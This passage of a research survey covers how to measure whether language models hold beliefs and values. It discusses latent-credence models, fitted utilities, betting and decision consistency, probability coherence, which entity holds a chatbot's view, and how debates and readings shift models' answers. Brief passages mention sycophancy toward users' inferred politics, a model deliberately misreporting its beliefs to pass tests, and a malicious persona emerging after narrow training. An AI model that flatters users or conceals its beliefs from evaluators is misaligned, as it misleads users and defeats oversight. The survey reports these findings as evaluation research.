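A model that prefers whichever option comes first will give the same answer every time to a fixed multiple-choice question, but this habit won't affect its essays or the bets it accepts. A belief should affect all three. Testers can therefore infer a hidden quantity from some of a model's answers and count it as a latent belief if it predicts the others well.

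### One number behind sixteen answers

Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested nine models in this way in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. In each of three domains, a model has to judge an unknown fact. In the first, it reads a real person's answers to a health survey and judges whether the person has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf and judges whether one of the players is secretly a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

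Each domain has 500 cases. For every case, the researchers sampled one answer to each of 16 prompts at temperature 1. The table shows the prompts for kidney disease.

| What the prompt asks for | Prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A probability | 1 | A number between 0 and 1 |
| A verbal rating | 1 | "Somewhat likely" |
| A range | 1 | Between 13% and 30% |
| A plain decision | 1 | Screen this patient or not |
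| A decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
| A bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| A decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

The examples in the last three rows are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result, since in each one it is better to act when the probability is above 20%. The other prompts of these kinds use thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%, with matching bets and costs.

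Smolin and Wilder assume that for each case the model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, and that its stated probabilities scatter around z. For a yes/no decision, they assume that

logit Pr(action) = a + b · logit(z)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The number a makes the model more or less ready to act whatever it believes, and b controls how sharply its choices respond to the belief. The researchers require b to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. Without restrictions like this, a single number could encode any pattern of answers.

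They estimated a and b for each prompt on most of the cases and held out 20% for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability judgments and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the judgments. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions correctly order two cases to which the model responded differently. Guessing scores 0.5.

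The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in their answers. Weaker models did much worse. The researchers dropped cases in which a model didn't give all 16 answers in the required format, which removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but almost none for the two GPT-5.6 models. The weaker models' scores may therefore describe only the cases they handled best.

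The researchers also tested the statistical model on situations it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to two kinds of decision prompt, such as bets and costs, and predicted decisions for the third kind. They then did the same with domains, fitting it to two and predicting decisions in the third. For the most capable language models, these predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly. Adding a second hidden number did not improve predictions for any kind of model, which suggests that one degree of belief per case was enough.

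Testers may not need 16 prompts. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. Performance was measured as how far concordance exceeded 0.5, so if the other answers together had a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would have more than 0.86. For weak models, a stated probability was a much poorer predictor.

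### Why the share of answers is not the credence

Suppose that a = 1.386 and b = 2 for the decision to screen a patient, and let z be the model's credence that the patient has the disease. The model is equally likely to recommend screening or not when a + b · logit(z) = 0, which happens at z = 1/3. If z = 0.5, then logit(z) = 0 and logit Pr(action) = 1.386, so the model recommends screening in 80% of samples. If a tester finds that it recommends screening in 70% of samples, its credence is about 0.43.

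If b were 10 and the threshold stayed at 1/3, the same model would recommend screening in 99.9% of samples at a credence of 0.5 and in about 2% at a credence of 0.25. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to such a sharp threshold. A capable model's near-unanimous answers may therefore show only which side of a threshold its credence is on.

The researchers also compared the thresholds they inferred with the ones in the instructions. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they plotted, the two were close. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of costs. Such a model might state a probability of 60% and still turn down a bet that paid two to one. Its answers would conflict, but an observer who knew its usual threshold for bets could predict the refusal from its belief. The researchers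 note that risk aversion could make such a refusal reasonable.

### From kidney disease to inheritance tax

These results concern facts that researchers can look up, and they describe many cases at once. A 75-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure is more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy 25-year-old, and a model that ranks such pairs consistently across its answers will have a high concordance. It may still be undecided about a patient whose z lies near the threshold, and split its decisions evenly.

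"Should the state abolish inheritance tax?" is a single question, so there is nothing to rank. A tester could create a set of cases by varying the size of the estate, the heirs' relationship to the deceased, or what the state would do with the money. If one number per case then predicted the model's recommendations, ratings and draft speeches, that would be good evidence that the model judges such taxes consistently, though it could still be split on outright abolition.

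An interpretationist, who judges beliefs by how well they explain behaviour, can take the kidney disease results as evidence that capable models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that these models have beliefs. The inferred belief can also change with the reasoning a model writes (see "Deciding whose view it is").

### Values as utilities

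A similar method works for preferences, where there may be no fact to be right about. Random-utility models, which economists use to study choices, assume that each option has a utility that varies somewhat from one choice to the next, and that the chooser takes whichever option is higher at that moment. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied a version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone to 23 language models. It gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

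P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose that abolishing inheritance tax has a mean utility 0.5 above keeping it as it is, and that each option has a variance of 0.5. The total variance is 1, so the model chooses abolition over keeping the tax Φ(0.5), or 69%, of the time. That figure alone is weak evidence for these numbers, because a difference of 2 with a total variance of 16 would also give 69%. Now suppose that the model also chooses keeping the tax over raising it 69% of the time, and that raising it has the same variance. Abolition is then 1.0 above raising the tax, so the formula predicts that the model will choose abolition over a rise 84% of the time, which a tester can check.

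Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and accepted only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picked "A" would appear indifferent. The utilities fitted to a model's answers predicted its choices more accurately for larger models.

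The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choices made by tossing a coin would form a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices did so in fewer than 1%. A rate that low requires decisive preferences as well as a consistent ranking. In the inheritance tax example, the ranking is perfectly consistent, but single choices would still form a cycle about 16% of the time. A model could pass this test and still be unsettled about inheritance tax, because an average over 500 very different outcomes is weak evidence about any two that are close together.

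Further tests checked whether the utilities behave like values. One used lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. For an agent that maximises expected utility, the utility of a lottery equals the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Larger models came closer to this pattern, both when they were given the probabilities and when they had to supply them, for example by valuing a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election at about the average for the possible Democratic winners. In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities apply outside the A/B format, although the models chose something else in a large minority of cases.

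The most controversial result compares the utility of human lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues fitted U(N) = k ln N + c to the utility of N lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Such ratios depend heavily on k, which measures how strongly the model's preferences respond to the number of people involved. Suppose two countries have the same k and their values of c differ by 0.5. If k is 0.5, one life in the favoured country equals e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7, lives in the other. If k is 0.2, it equals about 12. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a modest preference between countries when the model's choices depend little on how many people are involved.

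### Letting the model be indifferent

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison of lives using GPT-4o and 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. When given a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option in every comparison. They conclude that models' outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

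Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, writing that a model may deny favouring one country's people when asked outright, even though its forced choices show a pattern. Like other neutral answers, such a denial from GPT-4o could mean that it is withholding a preference or that it has none. If it has none, the forced choices would show only how it breaks ties.

To test whether GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country affects more than its forced choices, a tester could ask it to divide medical supplies between hospitals in two countries. The prompt would allow equal shares and would not mention the value of a life. If the model gave less to the country it had ranked lower, and did so again after the tester swapped the countries' names, the forced choices would have revealed something that affects its conduct. If it divided the supplies equally, the ranking would matter only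 when something prevented an equal split.

Khan and her colleagues' result is narrower than their conclusion. It concerns one model and a question to which "equal" is the obvious answer, and it does not explain why cycles were rare among 500 outcomes. They also averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so they did not directly check the ten-to-one figure. Still, their experiment, like the results of Mahajan and colleagues, suggests that forced choices can record a preference where there is little or none.

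Khan and colleagues also tested five models on 180 international survey questions. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between 15 countries. This is a demanding standard of consistency, because national averages pool many people and so differ less than individuals do.

In another experiment, the models rated pairs of job application letters that the researchers had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking the models for reasons before they rated the letters significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. So did changing the model's role between hiring manager, job applicant and career coach. A hiring manager and an applicant could reasonably look for different things in a letter, though the researchers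 call the change of role trivial. They accept that models' preferences may be stable in some narrower circumstances.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs from many answers. A tester who has only a model's stated probability has to find out whether it is related to what the model does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which Wilder co-wrote, proposes two tests for this that don't require knowing the model's preferences.

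The sufficiency test checks whether a model's decisions contain any information about the facts that its stated probability lacks. Suppose a model gives each of 300 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 90 of them turn out to have it. The stated probability is right on average. But in separate conversations, the model diagnosed heart disease in 100 of these patients, and 50 of those had it, compared with 40 of the other 200. The diagnoses then contain information about who has heart disease that the stated probability left out.

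The monotonicity test checks whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. If a model choosing between screening and not screening screens more often at 40% than at 20%, it shouldn't screen less often at 60% than at 40%. With more than two options, the test checks whether some ranking of the actions, by how much better they are when the patient has the disease, fits the whole pattern of choices.

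The researchers applied both tests to four medical tasks and four models: GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, a model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. Using the model's decision along with its stated probability, rather than the probability alone, reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the others. Nine combinations clearly passed the monotonicity test, six were consistent with a weaker form of monotonicity and one failed.

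Yamin and colleagues say that an agent which fails the sufficiency test must know more than it reports. This need not involve concealment, because they asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, and the reasoning in each could draw on different details of the case. A decision would then add information just as a second doctor's opinion does. Smolin and Wilder's method reduces this problem by combining many answers. When they used it, the decisions of capable models contained little further information about the facts.

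A model that passes both tests behaves like some roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief. Yamin and her colleagues describe passing as closer to failing to refute the stated belief than to proving that the model holds it. A sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might also pass.

### Betting against one's own forecast

Studies of somewhat older models found larger gaps between stated confidence and action. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave them market odds and $100 to bet.

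The right bet depends on both the forecast and the odds. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 75%, the model should bet against the event, because a contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen costs 25 cents and is worth 40 cents by the model's own estimate. In every version of the experiment, every model bet on the side implied by its stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the opposite side.

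GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin, so they could do the necessary reasoning. The odds don't explain the result either. The models saw them only when they bet, and could reasonably have treated them as evidence and moved towards the market's estimate. But moving part of the way, from 60% to 70% for instance, doesn't change which side is the better bet. The models also mostly bet on the same side under two different instructions about how to value money, so their bets were fairly consistent with one another. This suggests that something other than their stated confidence was driving the bets.

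In Pal and colleagues' other experiments, confidence and action were moderately related. Models answering trivia questions could use a search tool if they were unsure, and most used it somewhat more often when their confidence was low. When a user told them that an answer was wrong, they tended to defend the answers they were more confident in. GPT-4o did this more consistently than the Gemini models. Across the experiments, a model's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy, was only weakly correlated with how consistently it acted on that confidence (0.17 on average).

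*Confident at the moment of action* (2026) points out that calibration and consistent action are separate matters. A model could be badly overconfident and still act exactly as its confidence implies. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence better predicted whether a model would commit to an answer than whether the answer was right. This is encouraging for someone studying a model's beliefs, since false beliefs are still beliefs, but discouraging for a user who wants to know whether to trust an answer.

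Evidence about whether models act rationally on their confidence is mixed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often describe their uncertainty accurately but act as if mistakes carried almost no penalty, even when the penalty is severe. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models decide whether to take on paid tasks that they might fail, and found their decisions approximately rational given the chances of success they reported.

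The studies may disagree partly because they define rationality differently. If a model ignores penalties, its threshold stays the same even when the instructions imply that it should change. An observer might still predict the model's choices from its belief, but not by assuming that it follows the instructions. The study of paid tasks assumed only that a rational model prefers more money to less, so it could allow for many attitudes to risk. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes further work by Yamin and others in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user had specified. When a model's actions don't match its stated confidence, the mismatch can therefore be evidence that it holds a value, as well as evidence against a belief.

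### Whether the probabilities fit together

Testers can also compare a model's probabilities with one another. Suppose a model estimates that 40% of patients like this one smoke, and that the chance of the disease is 30% for smokers among them and 10% for non-smokers. Its overall estimate should be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%. If it gives 25%, its estimates are incoherent, whatever the true rate is.

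Yamin and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their medical tasks. The language models' numbers were usually much less coherent than those of a standard statistical method trained on the true rates. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this one. The researchers argue that an agent can sincerely hold and act on beliefs that break the rules of probability.

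In an early study, *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that models gave incoherent probabilities and that their errors systematically resembled people's. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities a model gives in separate conversations often break basic rules. For example, the probabilities of all the possible answers may not add up to 1. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation, but this is a weaker achievement because a model can choose later numbers to fit the ones it has already given.

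Coherence also applies to changes of mind. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of a disease and says that a test detects 90% of cases but also comes back positive for 10% of healthy people. According to Bayes' theorem, a positive result should raise its estimate to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models' updates depart from this rule. Depending on how the model took in the evidence, its updates either were nearly Bayesian or seemed to follow a heuristic it had learned. The heuristic updates often led to better results on the task than exact calculation did.

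This can happen when some of the numbers in the calculation are wrong. If the test in the example actually comes back positive for 30% of healthy people, the correct answer is 43%. A model that answered 50% would be incoherent, but closer to the truth than one that calculated 69% from its own mistaken figure. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is inaccurate. The result means that a model's stated assumptions may be a poor guide to the conclusion it will reach.

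Larger models tend to be more coherent. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested base models from five families and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem. *From Drift to Coherence* had models generate a series of answers to the same multiple-choice question and found that their probabilities drifted over the first answers. A coherent agent shouldn't expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction just because it has answered again. Testers who want independent samples should therefore start a new conversation for each one.

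### Stated values and conduct

Values are harder to compare with conduct than probabilities are, because there is no formula for what someone who values honesty should do in a given situation. Researchers usually give models a questionnaire about their values, then see which values the models favour when making choices in concrete scenarios. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several such comparisons that found substantial differences between models' questionnaire answers and their choices.

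*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the values that ten models and 47 people reported with the values they acted on. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Neither group's actions matched its reported values closely, and the models did only slightly worse than the people.

Unreliable measurements lower the correlation between questionnaire and scenario results even when the underlying values match well. If the questionnaire and the scenarios each had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.53 would appear as 0.32. Researchers should therefore repeat both measurements before they conclude that a model doesn't act on its values. Questionnaires also measure values one at a time, while scenarios often bring them into conflict, so a model that rates honesty and kindness equally highly must sometimes sacrifice one for the other.

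*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the values that models stated with the dialogue they then wrote in 4,941 scenarios. The dialogue often failed to match the stated values, even when the models first reasoned explicitly about what to do. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue brought it closer to those values than intervening in the reasoning did. A model's explanation of how its values led to an answer is therefore weak evidence that they did.

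To test a model's view on inheritance tax, a tester could infer the model's ranking of tax policies from half of a set of paired choices and check that ranking against the other half. The tester could then ask the model to draft a budget for an invented country, without mentioning inheritance tax, and see whether the ranking predicts how the draft treats that tax. The paired choices should allow "no preference", and the tester should request the budget many times.

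## Deciding whose view it is

Suppose two people ask the same chatbot about inheritance tax on the same afternoon. One gets a firm recommendation to abolish the tax, the other to keep it, and each conversation stays consistent to the end. What counts as a holder of views determines whether one holder has contradicted itself or two have disagreed. A tester who pools answers from 100 conversations into a single rate assumes that they are all evidence about one holder.

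At least four things could hold the view. The first is the model, meaning the trained weights that every conversation shares. The second is an instance, which is those weights together with the text of one conversation. The third is a persona, a recognisable character such as the helpful assistant that most chatbots present by default. The fourth is the product people use, which adds a system prompt, stored notes about the user and sometimes several models that take turns.

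For consumer protection, it is often right to attribute the view to the product rather than the model. If a company's system prompt instructs its tax-advice app to recommend keeping a tax, the app will reliably do so, whatever the model would have recommended without the prompt. Testing the model without the system prompt therefore reveals little about the app. Someone studying the effects of training, however, should leave the company's instructions out of the test.

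### Models, conversations and threads

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks which of these entities a user is addressing. He defines a system as having a quasi-belief if people can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. He thinks a system with a core of consistent behaviour can have many quasi-beliefs, but lacks them on topics where it is too inconsistent. A chatbot could quasi-believe that Paris is the capital of France but have no quasi-belief about inheritance tax. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He thinks philosophers will eventually have to determine whether a model's beliefs are real.

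*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises what Chalmers looks for in a candidate entity. It should actually process the messages and produce the replies, persist through the conversation and form a single system. It should also have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, and these should be the ones that a theory attributes to it. Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate because it is an abstract function that need not run anywhere, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. A particular piece of hardware also falls short, because one server handles many users at once and successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in different states.

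That leaves what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing takes place. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to an Amazon shopping cart, which a shopper can use reliably even though it runs on machines around the world. But some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model within a conversation, and each switch would create a new virtual instance. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the last.

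His third reason for rejecting the model is weaker on some topics than on others. When Pfeffer and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the footbridge dilemma in 1,000 separate requests, it never said yes. Attributing opposition to the model predicts those answers as well as attributing it to 1,000 separate threads, and is much simpler. GPT-4o's answers to the lever question were scattered, so there is more reason to consider those conversations separately.

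The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, so the character that seems to persist is an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that such characters can have minds.

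Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores intermediate results for every token and draws on them later. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line to rhyme with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before the line began and steered the words towards it. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would have to process the transcript from scratch and might end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model probably replaces the mind that held the view with a new one. If a chatbot changes sides on inheritance tax just after such a switch, the user may not have persuaded it.

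### Personas as holders

Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas, which they define as stable sets of dispositions that people can recognise again and interpret as a character. One persona is the helpful assistant, and another is a malicious character that can appear after developers train a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. A model that plays Charles Darwin on request may only be playing a superficial role, with the assistant persona still underneath.

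On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. Beckmann and Butlin discuss conversations in which a user keeps asking a chatbot about its own experience until it claims to be conscious. Chalmers calls the resulting character Aura. If the assistant opposed inheritance tax and Aura supports it, there are two holders on the instance-persona view, but only one on the virtual instance view, whose character has changed. Defenders of the virtual instance view can point to Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whom people still regard as the same person even though his personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain. They can add that Aura has access to everything the assistant processed earlier in the conversation.

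The model-persona view identifies a mind with the mechanisms in a model that produce a persona's behaviour, whichever conversation they operate in. On this view, if a user loses an account and coaxes a persona called Aura back in a new conversation, it is to some extent the same Aura. The table shows how each view describes a contradiction in three situations.

| Holder | Two conversations with the default assistant | Assistant gives way to Aura in one conversation | Service switches models in one conversation |
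|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One inconsistent holder | One inconsistent holder | Two holders disagree |
| Virtual instance | Two holders disagree | One holder has changed | Two holders disagree |
| Thread | Two holders disagree | One holder has changed | One holder has changed |
| Instance-persona | Two holders disagree | Two holders disagree | Two holders disagree |
| Model-persona | One holder with conflicting branches | Two holders disagree | Two holders disagree |
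| Product | One inconsistent holder | One inconsistent holder | One inconsistent holder |

Conflicting conversations are a problem for the model-persona view. If one user credibly tells Aura about an event after the end of its training data, and another credibly tells it something incompatible, a single mind seems to believe both p and not-p at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin accept this consequence but consider it less serious than it looks. They compare the conversations to branches from one starting point. They argue that contradictory beliefs on two branches are no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since different experiences explain the difference in both cases.

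This reply works for beliefs that come from different information. It works less well when two users type the same words and get opposite answers, because neither conversation contains information the other lacks. The conversations differ only in the text the model has produced, so it matters how much that text affects what the model writes next.

### How reasoning separates instances

Smolin and Wilder measured this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases from each of their three domains. For each case, they had the model write five separate openings that reasoned about how likely the fact in question was, without asking it for a number. They then had the model continue from each opening five times, asking for a probability each time. This produced 25 probabilities per case, or 750 for each model in each domain.

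About half the variance in the probabilities for a case lay between openings (an intraclass correlation of around 0.5). If the 25 probabilities for a case had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, those that followed the same opening would have a standard deviation of about 7. Reasoning therefore gives an instance a belief that partly distinguishes it from other instances of the same model. The other half of the variance lay between answers that followed identical text, so the reasoning in the opening doesn't completely fix the belief. Some of that half may come from further reasoning, because the model was also asked to explain its reasoning before giving a probability.

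The result is compatible with the model itself holding beliefs, because the calculation leaves out differences between cases. Suppose a model gives one patient probabilities between 5% and 15%, and another between 60% and 80%. It would rank the two patients the same way in every conversation, even if the conversations' openings explained half the variance in each patient's probabilities.

In a second experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 openings per case and asked all 16 of their questions after each one. As in their main study, they used some of the answers to predict the others. The predictions were usually better than chance even when the evidence came from a different opening on the same case, and they generally improved, sometimes substantially, when it came from the same opening. An observer who wants to predict a model's answers should therefore know both which model it is and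 how it has reasoned so far.

A tester could run the same experiment on inheritance tax and find 70% agreement overall. If 70% of openings always led to agreement and 30% always led to disagreement, each instance would have a view once it had reasoned, and the model would only tend to form one view more often than the other. If every opening instead led to agreement 70% of the time, the instances would be as divided as the model.

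### What a long conversation or a book does

An instance may also change its answers as its conversation grows. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asked models the same questions before and after they had debated or read something. In the debates, two models from different companies argued opposite sides for ten rounds. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one of the models would have refused on safety grounds. Afterwards, GPT-5 changed its choice between two statements in 54.7% of cases.

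The figure counts reversed choices, not how far GPT-5 moved. On a separate scale from 0 to 100, its ratings moved away from its original side by an average of 29.2 points. The researchers chose questions on which models tend to disagree, so GPT-5 would probably change fewer answers on ordinary moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 24.9% of its choices in the same kind of debate.

In the reading test, models answered 51 political questions before and after reading books and other texts of up to 80,000 words. Grok 4 reversed an average of 27.2% of its answers across seven conservative and seven progressive texts, although according to the abstract the reversals followed texts from "the opposing position". It reversed about 34% after a conservative text and 20% after a progressive one. Geng and colleagues suggest that conservative texts had more effect because most of the models' original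 answers were progressive, so more of them could move right.

Some reversed choices were not clear changes of position. After each progressive text, Grok 4 reversed between 14% and 28% of its choices, but its average rating on the 100-point scale moved by no more than 1.2 points. After the conservative texts, its ratings moved by 10 to 56 points. Sampling noise alone will also produce some reversals when a model is asked twice, so a before-and-after comparison needs a control in which the model reads nothing.

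The models' actions changed too. In one test on the moral dilemmas, a model had to say what it would do as the official in charge, and another model judged which side the decision favoured. By this measure, GPT-5 changed sides in 40.6% of cases after the debates. In the reading experiment, models had to complete tasks with software tools. In one task, the model worked at a border checkpoint and could approve or deny a traveller whose documents were missing. A denial counted as support for stricter immigration controls, although a model might also deny entry because the rules require it.

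Grok 4 changed its tool choices in 23.3% of cases after reading a text, according to the main results, though the separate figures for the 14 texts average about 33%. The largest changes, between 59% and 70%, followed four of the conservative texts. But for most models, reading a text changed tool choices about as often as doing web research on it. GPT-5 changed 10.1% of its tool choices after reading and 9.9% after research, whereas it reversed 13.5% of its stated answers after reading and only 1.7% after research. Many of its changed tool choices may therefore be noise. Even if a model's answers and actions changed at similar overall rates, they may not have changed on the same issues.

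### Which arguments move which models

The debates mixed arguments with social pressure. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) kept the question neutral and varied only the accompanying arguments. It took 107 disputed issues, ranging from gun control to whether golf is a sport, from a website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica, along with arguments that people had written for each side. Five models answered on all the issues, and four more answered on the ten that most divided the first five. The models saw no arguments, arguments for one side only, an equal number for each side, or three for one side and one for the other. The researchers collected 90 answers for each combination of issue and arguments, using six wordings.

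Without arguments, the models took the same side at least 95% of the time in 38.6% of combinations of model and issue. Arguments often changed their answers, and a single one could be enough. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, it gave a negative verdict every time. When one of the arguments was in favour, it gave a negative verdict only 6.7% of the time. Yet each of the five models that answered on the full set had issues on which even one-sided arguments didn't change its answer.

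Triedman and Shmatikov gave each model a score for how readily and how far arguments changed its usual stance. On the ten most disputed issues, Grok 3 had the highest score and Grok 3 mini the lowest, so models from the same company can differ a great deal. Claude Opus 4 scored highest on the full set of issues, but it had often declined to answer when the prompt included no arguments (83.3% of the time on gun control, for example). It stopped declining when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. The scoring seems to count a move from refusing to taking a side as a change of stance, which would exaggerate how persuadable Opus 4 is.

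The study also tested whether the same arguments persuade different models. It measured how often each model took the "pro" side when a given argument was present, then correlated these rates between models. The median correlation was 0.72 for models from the same family and 0.51 for models from different families. Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost no correlation with the others. These correlations partly reflect agreement about the issues themselves. Two models that always oppose school uniforms will have similar rates for every argument about uniforms, even if no argument affects either of them. Comparing how far each argument moves a model from its original answers would be a better test.

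### A change of mind or no view

A small change in a model's beliefs can cause a large swing in its answers. Suppose a model tends to endorse a claim when its credence is above one half, with the steep response that Smolin and Wilder found in stronger models (b = 10 in their formula, and a = 0). If an argument lowers its credence from 0.57 to 0.43, the share of answers that endorse the claim drops from 94% to 6%. A reasonable person might make the same modest revision after hearing a fair objection. Testers should therefore ask for a probability or a rating as well as a verdict.

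A model may also have a view even if either side can persuade it. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers on whether to take down historic statues were evenly split when it saw no arguments. It favoured removal every time after arguments for removal, and opposed it 97.2% of the time after arguments against. With three arguments for removal and one against, it favoured removal 93.3% of the time, but with three against and one for, it opposed removal only 59.4% of the time. Haiku may have had a slight leaning towards removal that the even split concealed, or the arguments for removal may have been stronger.

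A tester can learn more from what causes a shift and how far it spreads. Someone who changes their mind about inheritance tax because they learn that it raises little money should also change their forecast of its revenue. They should return to their old view if the figure turns out to be wrong, and a text about gardening should make no difference. If a model's verdict shifts without any of these connections, the tester has little reason to say that the model held a view before or holds one now. Geng and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after the conversation or reading, so their results don't show how long the changes last.

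Geng and colleagues tested whether the shifts depended on relevant passages. Using three conservative texts and ten of the political topics, they replaced the sentences most closely related to each topic with a note that content had been removed. Grok 4 reversed 90% of its answers after reading the full texts, and the same share when 200 sentences per topic were missing. The researchers conclude that the broader framing of the texts matters more than specific information about a topic. But Grok 4 also reversed 90% of its answers after reading only the 50 most relevant sentences, so relevant sentences were enough to cause the shift, but not necessary.

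Removing those sentences also doesn't make a text irrelevant. A book that defends tradition and warns against state power contains reasons that bear on gun control, even if it never mentions guns. To find out whether a model responds to reasons or only to a text's political slant, the tester would also need books of the same length with no political content, and politically slanted ones that give no reasons.

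A comparison of persuasion techniques counts more strongly against the idea that models respond to reasons. Geng and colleagues ran a version of the debates in which one model was told to persuade the other using a single technique. GPT-5 reversed 72.7% of its choices when the persuader cited facts and research, and 64.4% when it cited endorsements from respected people. Endorsements worked slightly better than facts on DeepSeek V3.1, and equally well on GPT-OSS-120B. Facts worked clearly better only on Claude Sonnet 4, which reversed 27.2% of its choices in response to facts and 15.1% in response to endorsements. An expert's endorsement can be a reason to change a choice, but it is rarely as good a reason as the evidence behind it.

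### Reasons and the user's identity

Telling a model that a user is conservative suggests which answer on inheritance tax the user would like to hear, but gives the model no reason to think differently about the tax. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users sycophancy, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) traces it to training. Models learn to produce answers that human raters find useful, and raters may prefer answers that agree with them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that invented biographies moved models towards the user's politics. They also cite earlier work in which larger models and those trained to follow instructions were more sycophantic on political questions.

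*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) proposes that ordinary tests may have the same problem, because a model may infer who is asking even when nobody says so. If questions from a political survey suggest that the user is a liberal academic, left-leaning answers may partly reflect that inference. The study gave six leading models the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. It then repeated the test, the smaller Pew set and the 500 most partisan questions from the larger set, introducing the user as a progressive Democrat or a conservative Republican.

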